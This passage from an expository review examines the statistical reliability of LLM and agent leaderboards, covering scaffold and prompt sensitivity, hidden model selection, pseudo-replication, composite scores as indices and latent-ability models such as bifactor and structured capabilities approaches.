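The same distinction matters for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counted each level of reasoning effort as a separate model.

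Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. The formula for ranking models explains why a longer benchmark may not help:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/tasks + *MS*/scaffolds + *R*/(tasks × scaffolds))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *MT* is the interaction between model and task, *MS* is the interaction between model and scaffold, and *R* is the residual. Adding tasks shrinks the *MT* and *R* terms in the denominator but does not change *MS*/scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain on any of the nine benchmarks would be about 0.10.

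Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks would help more if the aim is to rank models across varied work. The projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI judges, such as those that mark the office tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. If a judge favours some systems over others, adding items will not remove the bias, but adding judges may.

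The estimates for scaffolds are uncertain because each benchmark in the agent data has only two or three scaffolds. When two scaffolds run the same models on the same Online-Mind2Web tasks, the estimated agreement between their model rankings is 0.15, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the same leaderboard in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 percentage points on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. That figure may not be typical, because only two of the 24 models on this benchmark had results with both scaffolds in the data that Hardy, Azam and colleagues used.

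*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, found that scores depended more on the model than on the harness. Across its benchmarks, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on the score scale, about five times the 0.087 difference between the best and worst harnesses. But the analysis includes only main effects. A harness that adds 10 points to one model and takes 10 from another would have no main effect, even though it could reverse their order.

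### Prompts and evaluation software

Running every model in the same set-up, as Hugging Face did, removes the main effects of the prompt and the software from the ranking, but not their interactions with the model. If a set-up suits some models better than others, using it for every model gives the same ones an advantage every time.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) measured how large such effects can be by testing 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups that an evaluator could reasonably use. The set-ups differed in option order, prompt format and scoring method. Scoring was based either on the answer the model wrote or on a comparison of the probabilities it gave to the text of each option.

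The score of one model, gemma4-31b, ranged from 31% to 89%. On average, the other set-ups reversed the order of 29% of model pairs relative to a reference set-up. Four models came first at least once, but two of them did so in only one set-up each, by margins of one and three questions. The other two won clearly, gemma4-31b in 16 set-ups and qwen3-14b in eight. When Parupudi labelled the options with digits instead of letters and kept the question wording, the winner changed from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b for every order of the options.

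The scoring method had the largest effect. On average, the models answered 60% of questions correctly under every order of the options, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under every scoring method. When the software compared probabilities, gemma4-31b fell from first place to ninth or tenth, and mixtral-8x7b rose from eleventh to first or second. Only two of the 26 set-ups used this method, so a different way of comparing probabilities might give different results.

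Parupudi also argues that the data don't support any ordering of neighbouring models, because neighbours are practically tied on the questions that are stable for both. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 set-ups or wrong in all 26. This test seems too strict, because a stable question can separate two models only if one always gets it right and the other always gets it wrong. If a model does little better than guessing in just one set-up, as gemma4-31b does, few of the questions it can normally answer remain stable. The changes of winner are stronger evidence that the set-up matters.

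*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found smaller effects when it tested 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Even so, the rank correlation between prompts (Kendall's tau) was 0.68, so about one pair of models in six changed order. Most of these changes were among models in the middle of the ranking, and the best and worst groups stayed separate.

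Averages can also hide a few large effects. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Across different prompts, the standard deviation of a model's score on a task was typically 2% to 6% of the mean score, but for one family of models it reached 30% to 45% on some tasks.

Evaluation software can also change scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested other teams' models with its own software and compared 18 results with the published ones. The median difference was about two points, but two coding results differed by about 13. Dream-7B, for example, scored 44.5 on HumanEval, compared with a published 57.9. The original teams had used different settings to generate the answers or process them afterwards. Two points is often enough to change a model's place on a crowded leaderboard, and readers comparing scores from two companies' announcements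 usually can't tell whether the effect of different test settings is closer to two points or 13.

### Choosing which model to submit

Submitters can test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Even if all the versions are equally good, one will be luckier than the others on a particular set of questions. The expected gain from luck is roughly

gain = expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws × standard error × √(1 − correlation between the versions' errors)

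where *k* is the number of versions. For 27 versions, the expected maximum is about 2.0. With IFEval's standard error of 2.1 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 4.2 points too high if their errors were unrelated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.92, the gain would be only 1.2 points, because the versions would tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use 27 hidden versions as their reference case because Meta reportedly tested that many variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release. They also measured how correlated the errors were among closely related models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a composite of GSM8K and MMLU, the correlation was 0.46 if they imagined drawing new questions and 0.92 if they imagined drawing new MMLU subjects. Outsiders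 usually know neither the number of hidden versions nor how correlated their errors are, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand under different assumptions about the correlation.

Of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even without hidden selection, which is unsurprising with so many models so close together. One of the three significant gaps would no longer be significant if the submitter had tested three or more versions. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few gaps large enough to be significant in the first place.

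Selection can have a larger effect where people vote on answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, so the usual Elo formula would predict that the chosen model wins 64% of comparisons against an equally good one. In a test on the real Arena, submitting several variants could bring an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the company has found a better model.

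Luck inflates the top score even if nobody hides anything, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems and 500 tasks, they lowered the score shared by the two leading systems from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. They also found a leading group of 13 systems that they could not rank from the data. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private does not prevent this error, because it comes from having a limited number of tasks.

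### Pseudo-replication

Many entries on an open leaderboard are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Counting them as independent observations is pseudo-replication, like measuring 50 people 20 times each and reporting a sample of 1,000.

The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's analysis of MMLU include only 869 distinct checkpoints, or sets of trained weights, and only 50 combinations of base family and size. A correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.03 if all 1,000 models were independent, and 0.14 if models in the same combination were interchangeable, which would reduce the effective sample size to 50. The actual standard error is between these values. For example, if each combination had 20 models and the correlation within combinations were 0.5, the design effect would be 10.5, making the 1,000 models equivalent to about 95 independent ones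 and the standard error 0.10.

Paquin and Jain say that redundancy inflates statistical significance but not the size of effects. When they removed duplicate checkpoints, the correlations between models' abilities and their sensitivity to complex reasoning changed by no more than 0.002. But the share of the top 50 models overall that were not in the top 50 for STEM rose from 22% to 28.8%. Removing exact duplicates also leaves all distinct fine-tunes of the same base model in the data.

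Pseudo-replication can create or remove a general factor. In the invented table with models P, Q, R and S, the correlation between sums and formatting items was 0. Suppose people upload nine copies each of P, which solves everything, and S, which solves nothing. The table then has ten Ps, ten Ss, one Q and one R, and the correlation rises to 0.82. If they copy Q and R instead, it falls to −0.82. A factor analysis would show one dominant ability in the first case and two opposed abilities in the second, although no model has changed. More copies would make either result look more certain.

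Hardy and colleagues account for dependence between submissions from the same contributor when they decompose variance and when they later estimate ability. They don't correct for it when they compare six factor structures, so that comparison probably overstates statistical significance. The strength of the general factor in that comparison also depends on which base models were popular among submitters.

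### What the metadata cannot show about causes

The experiments on prompts and scoring methods can support causal conclusions because researchers kept the model and questions fixed and changed only the set-up. The leaderboard's metadata can't establish how contributors, architectures or tuning affect scores, because nobody assigned contributors to architectures at random.

Suppose a skilled team works only with Qwen and a less skilled team works only with Llama. If the Qwen models score five points higher, these scores alone can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the team. The statistical model will still divide the five points between the two, but the division will depend on its assumptions and on the rest of the data. Other submissions can help separate the effects if several contributors have used both architectures, but most combinations of contributor, architecture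 and deployment type are rare or missing.

Skilled contributors may also choose the architectures they expect to do best, and contributors may submit only their successes. Each factor's share of the variance depends on who takes part. If many beginners joined the leaderboard, the contributors' share would probably rise, even if no architecture or training method changed.

Hardy and colleagues warn that the quality of the metadata is unknown and that the contributor facet does not represent the causal effect of a person or company. The facet also includes undocumented differences in training data, computing power and tuning. To separate these causes, several teams would have to apply the same recipes to the same base models and publish every result.

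## The defence of the average as an index

The argument against composites assumes that people read a leaderboard ranking as a claim about capability, but a defender can reply that nobody has to read it that way. A consumer price index shows what a fixed basket of rent, bread, fuel and many other things costs compared with an earlier date. Economists don't suppose that a single hidden quantity causes all those prices. If rent makes up 30% of the basket and rises by 10% while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 3%, whether or not rents and bread prices usually move together.

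On this view, a composite only summarizes how a model did on a fixed set of tests, so it doesn't have to assume that the tests measure a single ability or that local independence holds.

### Reflective measures and formative indices

Psychometricians call a measure reflective if the attribute it measures causes the answers. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* uses life satisfaction as an example. Being more satisfied makes people more likely to agree that the conditions of their lives are excellent. The factor models fitted to leaderboards have the same form, with ability in place of satisfaction.

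In a formative index, the parts define the total. Socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation, is a common example. Someone who loses a well-paid job has lower status because the job was part of it. A reflective model would imply that an unobserved fall in status had caused the job loss.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, warn that researchers use "formative" for two different things. Divorce and moving house can cause stress, but stress exists apart from them and has other causes, so an equation for it needs an error term. A composite, by contrast, is exactly the weighted sum of its parts:

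composite = weight 1 × part 1 + weight 2 × part 2 + …

A leaderboard average is a composite in the sense that its weights are not estimates of causal effects, since a high score on MATH does not cause a model to be capable.

| | Reflective measure | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability behind the parts | Required for a single score | Not required |
| Local independence | Required | Not required |
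| Correlation between the parts | Expected | Not required |
| Units and weights | Depend on how the parts relate to the ability | Depend on the purpose of the index |
| Effect of removing a part | Mainly less precision | A different index |

The last row shows a drawback of treating the average as an index. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that changing the parts or the weights changes what a composite means. A leaderboard version with different benchmarks is therefore a new index, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier version. Statistical offices have the same problem when spending habits change and they update the basket of a price index. They can link the old and new series by calculating both baskets for an overlapping period.

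### Units and weights still need reasons

A price index has a natural unit, money, and its weights come from what households spend, so they don't depend on how statisticians label the goods. If bread is split into white and brown, the two categories share bread's weight. But on a leaderboard that weights benchmarks equally, splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight relative to the others.

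Leaderboard users could instead weight each kind of task by its share of their own work. Suppose 80% of a company's software repairs are routine and 20% are difficult. Model X completes 90% of routine repairs and 30% of difficult ones, while model Y completes 80% and 50%. X would complete 78% of the company's repairs and Y 74%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, Y would lead 65% to 60%. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of tasks.

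*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes between success on a benchmark's tasks, success on a stated target mix, and a score that also counts cost or delay. It warns against reading a ranking by one as a ranking by another. If Y's repairs cost half as much as X's, for example, the company might prefer Y even though X completes more repairs.

Current composites lack such a clear unit. Because v2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard corrects scores for guessing, a composite of 43 does not mean that a model got 43% of any set of tasks right. Artificial Analysis's index mixes percentages with a rescaled Elo rating. Equal weights are a simple convention, but a model's lead under them is not a reason to prefer it when other reasonable weights would put a different model first.

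An index also needs a reason for the direction in which each part counts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a composite of three refusal benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The average correlation between models' abilities on them was −0.18. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, so a model that refuses nearly everything can do well on the other two and badly on this one. An average of the three is a poor measure of the tendency to refuse, because refusing more tends to raise two of the scores and lower the third. It may still be a sensible index of appropriate behaviour, since users want models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

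### The psychometric dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have had a similar argument about adding up questionnaire answers. In *Thinking twice about sum scores*, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argue that a total implies a statistical model, because it correlates perfectly with the scores from a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same amount of noise. They conclude that researchers who use totals should justify those restrictions as they would any other statistical model.

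Their main example uses the results of 301 pupils on six measures, three of verbal skill and three of speed. Two pupils have the same total:

| Pupil | Verbal scores | Speed scores | Total | Estimated factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 4 | 3, 5, 5 | 28 | 1.43 |
| B | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 10, 7 | 28 | −0.88 |

The factor scores, in standard deviations, come from a model with one ability and loadings that differ between measures. The verbal measures load at about 0.8 and the speed measures at only about 0.2, so A appears far more able than B.

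Keith Widaman and William Revelle replied that McNeish and Wolf had the logic backwards. Adding up items does not require equal loadings. If a single factor explains the items well, a total is reasonable even when the loadings differ, and the loadings determine how to calculate the total's reliability. Fixed weights also make studies easier to compare, because estimated weights change from sample to sample.

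They also objected to the example, because a one-factor model fits these data badly. Its CFI is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a model with separate verbal and speed factors. The estimated factor score is therefore mostly a verbal score, and B's −0.88 does not show that B is faster than A. Neither the total nor the single factor score describes these two pupils well. With separate verbal and speed scores, the choice between totals and factor scores matters much less. McNeish and Wolf found that plain totals shared 99% of their variance with estimated factor scores for verbal skill and 96% for speed.

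Sijtsma and colleagues defend totals as a way to rank test takers, and they also argue that a total can be useful without measuring a latent variable. They compare it to the AEX, an index of 25 large companies on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They simulated 500 people, each with a different network of ten components that influenced one another and had no common cause. People with higher observed totals tended to have networks with a higher expected overall state. Sijtsma and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they think the value of a total ultimately depends on how well it predicts outcomes that matter in practice.

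The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2025) has no major disagreement with what Sijtsma and colleagues present, but worries about researchers who use totals without checking them. McNeish and Wolf had already accepted totals for rough purposes, such as a first interview with a patient or a classroom quiz. They had also conceded in a footnote that a sum may be closer to a formative index than to a reflective measure, but added that people who calculate sums often have an underlying attribute in mind.

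Both sides therefore accept that a total can be useful, and that anyone who treats it as the amount of one attribute should examine the structure of the items. Researchers often skip this check. McNeish and Wolf cite a review in which only 40 of 301 psychological studies (13%) gave evidence about internal structure. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half came with a justification that they measured what they should.

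### Testing the average by prediction

If predictive value justifies an index, we can check how well a leaderboard average predicts scores it does not include. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this with Artificial Analysis's results from 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so the main tests use those.

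Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (tasks that require tools) and τ³-Banking (banking procedures). Zhu asked whether these economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own, and whether several factors predicted scores on them better than one average. Before the analysis, Zhu set the thresholds for four hypotheses, one of which had two parts.

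| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance that benchmarks share | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | *R*² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505, the highest | Yes |
| Adjusting for release date reduces its share | A fall of at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 and more than on any other | It keeps only one factor overall | No |
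| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | Improvement clearly above zero, and in most of the four benchmarks | 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), with clear gains in three of four | Yes |

For the predictive test, Zhu set aside one economic benchmark at a time and predicted scores on it from the other eleven. Zhu predicted the scores for each fifth of the configurations with equations fitted to the other four fifths, re-estimating the factors each time so that no configuration's scores helped build the equation that predicted its own result.

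A plain average of the eleven benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. This difference appears in the table as a 0.037 fall in mean squared error, because the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

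These results come from ridge regression, a linear method. With two methods based on decision trees, the average beat the three factors on all four economic benchmarks. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods had larger errors overall and 96 configurations is a small sample for them. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method. The evidence that the average performs well is stronger than the evidence that several factors perform slightly better.

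That advantage also doesn't require economic tasks to depend on a separate ability. Each factor score is a weighted sum of the eleven benchmark scores, so a linear prediction from three factors is one too. The plain average did worse than another weighted average whose weights were fitted to the benchmark Zhu wanted to predict. This is a reason to choose weights for a purpose, which the index reading allows.

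The structural test could detect only a large second factor. The 12 standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first component accounts for 9.53, which leaves 2.47. Parallel analysis would have kept a second factor only if the second component accounted for more than 1.57, nearly two thirds of the remainder. It accounted for 0.91. That this test found no second factor is therefore weak evidence that economic tasks involve nothing distinct, and it is compatible with a small gain in prediction.

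The estimated first factor, used alone, explained 11% of the variance in economic scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the direction of this factor, so the estimate was probably unstable. The plain average avoids that problem because its weights are fixed.

Some of the average's predictive success comes from models improving over time. Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variance in economic scores. The average would probably predict less well among models released in the same month. Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period and advises leaderboards to report separate benchmark scores.

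### Why an impure score can predict well

A composite can predict well even when the assumptions behind a single score are false. Suppose each benchmark score has a variance of 1, with a loading of 0.8 on general ability and 0.6 on an unrelated ability specific to that benchmark. In an average of ten such benchmarks, general ability contributes a variance of 0.8² = 0.64. The specific abilities partly cancel and contribute only 0.6²/10 = 0.036. The correlation between this average and the score on a new benchmark of the same type is

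0.64 / √(0.64 + 0.036) = 0.78

Someone who knew each model's general ability exactly would achieve 0.80, so estimating it separately could hardly improve the prediction.

However, good prediction does not show what the average measures. If the old benchmarks and the new one are all multiple-choice, skill at choosing between options will help the average predict the new scores, but that skill may not help predict how well a model writes a report. Zhu's test has this limitation because its predictors and the scores it predicts come from the same leaderboard. To support the argument from predictive value, the average would have to predict outcomes outside the leaderboard, such as whether a company's staff accept a model's work.

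### Which uses the index reading protects

An average read as an index supports a claim about a stated mix of tasks, such as "this model completed more of these tasks, weighted in this way". That claim holds even if the tasks measure several abilities or the answers are correlated. Extending it to untried tasks still requires a margin of error that accounts for the correlation.

Users can also draw up a rough shortlist from the average, provided that it predicts performance on the kind of work they care about. Zhu's results make this plausible for economic tasks. A user could take the ten models with the highest averages, check their separate scores, and test them on real work. Small differences in the average are a poor reason to exclude a model, especially one whose strengths match the job.

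Treating the average as an index does not justify the claim that one model is generally more capable than another, because that claim extends to tasks outside the basket. It needs evidence that results on the tests carry over to those tasks. Artificial Analysis goes beyond an index when it describes its composite as a synthesis of overall intelligence. A defender who treats the score as an amount of intelligence cannot dismiss evidence about structure by saying that the score is only an index.

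*A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* makes a similar point about a business index calculated from word counts. It leaves open whether the index is reflective or formative, but argues that anyone who treats the total as one quantity, comparable across firms and years, assumes a common measurement model. The argument holds for a total that researchers present as the amount of "digital transformation", or of intelligence, but it is too strict for a plain count, since we can compare how many tasks two models completed without any theory of ability.

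Treating the average as an index also does not support conclusions about why a score changed. Suppose a new training method raises a model's average on six equally weighted benchmarks by 4 points. The model may have gained 4 points on every benchmark, or 24 points on IFEval and nothing on the others. The index is correct in both cases, but to credit the method with better reasoning, a developer would need the separate scores and a comparison in which only the training method changed.

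## Estimating latent abilities instead of averaging

A composite score alone is not enough to determine why a model's score changed or whether one model is generally more capable than another. Several researchers have therefore replaced the average with abilities estimated by a statistical model. Each method drops some of the composite's assumptions but keeps others or adds new ones.

### One ability per benchmark

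The simplest replacement for averaging is to use item response theory (IRT) to estimate one ability for each model on each benchmark. This method doesn't assume that all items are equally informative, but it still assumes unidimensionality and local independence.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used this method to shorten the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had 28,632 items in six benchmarks. They had answers from more than 5,000 models. They first removed items that nearly every model solved and items that hardly correlated with the total score. After reducing each benchmark to 350 items, they fitted IRT models and calculated how much each item reveals about a model's ability. In the two-parameter model,

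information = discrimination² × probability of success × probability of failure

An item with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1 for a model with a 50% chance of solving it, but only 0.36 for a model with a 90% chance. The researchers divided the range of abilities into bands and chose the most informative item for each band. This left 858 items, about 3% of the original number.

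Scores on these items predicted the average of the six benchmark scores with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size had an error of 0.80 points, so careful selection helped, but random selection also worked well. A single factor accounted for 79% of the variance in the six estimated abilities and correlated at 0.94 with the plain average.

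These results show that a short test can stand in for a long one, but not that either test measures a single ability. Kipnis and colleagues judged the short test by how well it reproduced the original scores, so if the original average mixes several abilities, a good reconstruction mixes them too. Removing items that hardly correlated with the total may also have removed some evidence of a second ability.

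Part of the accuracy comes from using items from one benchmark to help predict scores on the others. Predicting each full benchmark score from that benchmark's own selected items gave an average error of 1.6 points, and using the items from all six benchmarks reduced it to 1.24. This works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, but the predictions can be misleading for a model that is unusually weak on just one of them.

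### Latent regression step by step

Hardy and colleagues drop the assumption that each benchmark measures one ability. They also estimate from the data how much each item counts, instead of treating points on different benchmarks as equal. They still assume local independence, now among models with the same general ability and the same six specific abilities, but they found residual dependence in this structure too.

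Their method has two layers. The first is the bifactor model, and the second is a regression for each of its seven abilities:

ability = baseline + slope × log₁₀(number of parameters) + tuning effects + contributor effect + remainder

The method estimates both layers together because calculating benchmark scores first and then regressing them on size can distort the comparison between benchmarks. Suppose ability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in size. If one benchmark's score rises by 0.8 points per unit of ability and another's by 0.4, size will seem to help half as much on the second, even though the underlying ability grows equally fast. The contributor effect is meant to limit pseudo-replication.

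As in their comparison of structures, Hardy and colleagues fitted the model to small random samples of items, this time using 500 samples. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

### What model size predicts

The table shows how much each ability changes when the number of parameters increases tenfold. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of the ability.

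| Ability | Change per tenfold increase in size | Slope reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Slope reliability measures how stable a slope is:

slope reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

A reliability of 0.97 means that the slope relating general ability to size varies around 1.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so size predicts general ability strongly and consistently. MMLU-Pro is the only benchmark whose specific ability also rises much with size, which Hardy and colleagues attribute to larger models having more knowledge.

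They also suggest that increasing size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, because the slopes for GPQA and BBH are close to zero. But these slopes measure only how size affects what remains after accounting for general ability. For a BBH item with a general loading of 1 and a specific loading of 0.5, a tenfold increase in size raises the log-odds of success by 1.05 − 0.5 × 0.05, or about 1.03, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 74%. Larger models do get better at BBH, but mostly through the ability that all six benchmarks share.

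Tuning matters more for some specific abilities. Models submitted with a chat template, which formats each question as a conversation, had an IFEval ability 1.82 units higher than otherwise similar models, with a reliability of 0.99. Their MuSR ability was 1.03 units lower, but with a reliability of only 0.47. Like the residuals between IFEval and MuSR items, this pattern could reflect either a trade-off between instruction following and flexible reasoning or an effect of the test format.

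For raw benchmark scores, the size slope had a reliability of only 0.53, meaning that its standard deviation across combinations of benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type was 94% of its average. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative.

The reliabilities of 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for latent abilities measure different kinds of stability, so the gap between them doesn't show that estimating latent abilities raised reliability. The raw-score figure counts differences between benchmarks as instability, whereas the latent regression gives each benchmark its own slope. Slope differences that involve the benchmark make up 53% of the instability in raw scores. Without them, the raw-score reliability would be 0.70.

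The remaining gap may also come from how the variance of the latent slope is defined. One appendix defines it as variation between contributors, but another calculates it from variation between samples of items. The published code does not give each contributor its own slope, so the 0.97 probably reflects item samples. In that case, the slope hardly depends on which items the researchers drew, but size may not help every contributor's models equally. Hardy and colleagues caution that the two reliabilities are not directly exchangeable.

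### Why the new ranking is not necessarily better

The ranking by estimated general ability has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the published one. Kendall's tau is 0.66, so the two rankings order about 17% of model pairs differently. They share about 90% of the models in the top tenth and 64% of those in the bottom 1%, but only one of the roughly 43 in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues take this as evidence that ecosystem noise strongly affects the top positions.

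If both sets of scores were normally distributed with this correlation and differed only by random noise, we would expect about 20 of the 43 models in the top 1% and about 65% of those in the top tenth to stay there. More of the top tenth stayed than this, and far fewer of the top 1% did, so something systematic probably changed the rankings of the leading models.

One likely cause is that general ability leaves out specific skills. A model that is exceptionally good at following instructions gains points on the composite through IFEval, but its IFEval-specific ability does not count towards its general ability. If it loses first place for this reason, the change reflects a difference in what the two rankings measure, not the correction of an error.

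The other likely cause is that the regression uses size and tuning to estimate each model's ability. Roughly,

estimate = weight × ability suggested by the model's answers + (1 − weight) × ability predicted from its size and tuning

The weight on a model's answers is close to their reliability, which for general ability was about 0.85 in small samples of items. That leaves about 0.15 for the regression prediction. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion have the same tuning and give identical answers. The regression predicts that the larger one has 1.05 units more ability, so its estimate is 0.15 × 1.05, or about 0.16 units, higher. Among 4,281 models with normally distributed abilities, a model that is one standard deviation above the mean would rise about 160 places with this increase.

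Averaging over 500 samples of items does not remove this effect, because every sample pulls the estimate towards the same predicted value. The samples together contain far more answers than any one of them, so size and tuning would have much less influence if the researchers could fit all the answers at once.

Large school surveys such as PISA use the same kind of regression, but to describe groups. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so individual results are unreliable. Suppose two groups differ by one unit of ability and the test has a reliability of 0.5. Pulling every pupil's estimate halfway towards the overall average shrinks the gap between the groups to 0.5, while pulling each estimate towards the pupil's own group average keeps the gap at 1.

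The surveys then draw several "plausible values" for each pupil from the range of abilities that fits the pupil's answers and background. This preserves the spread of abilities as well as the averages. But plausible values are unsuitable as marks for individual pupils, because two pupils with identical answers could get different results if their parents' education differed.

For the same reason, latent regression is better suited to estimating how ability changes with model size than to determining which of two models is more able. The change in order shows that the ranking depends on the method, but not which ranking is right. Researchers could find out by testing which ranking better predicts results on tasks outside the leaderboard, but Hardy and colleagues do not report such a test. In Zhu's study of the Artificial Analysis data, a single estimated factor predicted held-out benchmarks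 far worse than a plain average did.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns also includes model size in the statistical model, but does so to test whether the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. His structured capabilities model combines two earlier approaches. Factor models give each benchmark its own error but ignore size. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, connect size with benchmark results through principal components, but they don't separate shared ability from error specific to one benchmark.

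He fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 models from v2 on 19 BBH subtasks. First, he corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds. The model then explains them with two equations:

score on a subtask = sum of (loading × capability) + error

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Parallel analysis suggested five capabilities, so the method drops the assumption of a single ability. It also no longer treats percentage points as equal intervals. It still assumes that all questions within a subtask are equally difficult and that errors on different subtasks are unrelated.

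On the log-odds data, including size lowered the Akaike information criterion (AIC) from 222,038 to 218,743. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. By absolute measures, however, the version without size fitted slightly better (a CFI of 0.984 compared with 0.978). The version with size assumes that size affects the scores only through the five capabilities, and the data don't fully fit that assumption. The lower AIC shows that size helps explain the scores, but not that the five factors are better measures of capability.

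Kearns gives more weight to the disappearance of the dominant factor. In a conventional factor analysis of the raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, whereas in the structured model the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor in earlier studies, including that of Ilić and Gignac, is best understood as a proxy for model size.

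But his own comparison suggests that switching to log-odds, rather than controlling for size, broke up the dominant factor. When he used log-odds without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. The new factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still lie behind them.

Controlling for size weakens the relationship between subtasks, but much of it remains. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Even a strong relationship with size would not make general ability an illusion, just as a tape measure still measures children's height even though older children are usually taller.

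He also tested whether the capabilities predict results on new tasks. For each subtask, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the 80% of models with the lowest scores, and applied it to the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Both methods that use other subtasks clearly did better than using size alone. The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). A paired test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, is more sensitive but still gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. The temporal sequences subtask alone accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. The structured model was also the only one to estimate capabilities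 from log-odds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from including size or allowing for error.

### Limits of estimated abilities

Even a correct factor structure does not determine each model's abilities exactly. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy. In 1955 Louis Guttman showed how far apart two sets of factor scores can be when both fit the data equally well:

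lowest possible correlation = 2 × reliability − 1

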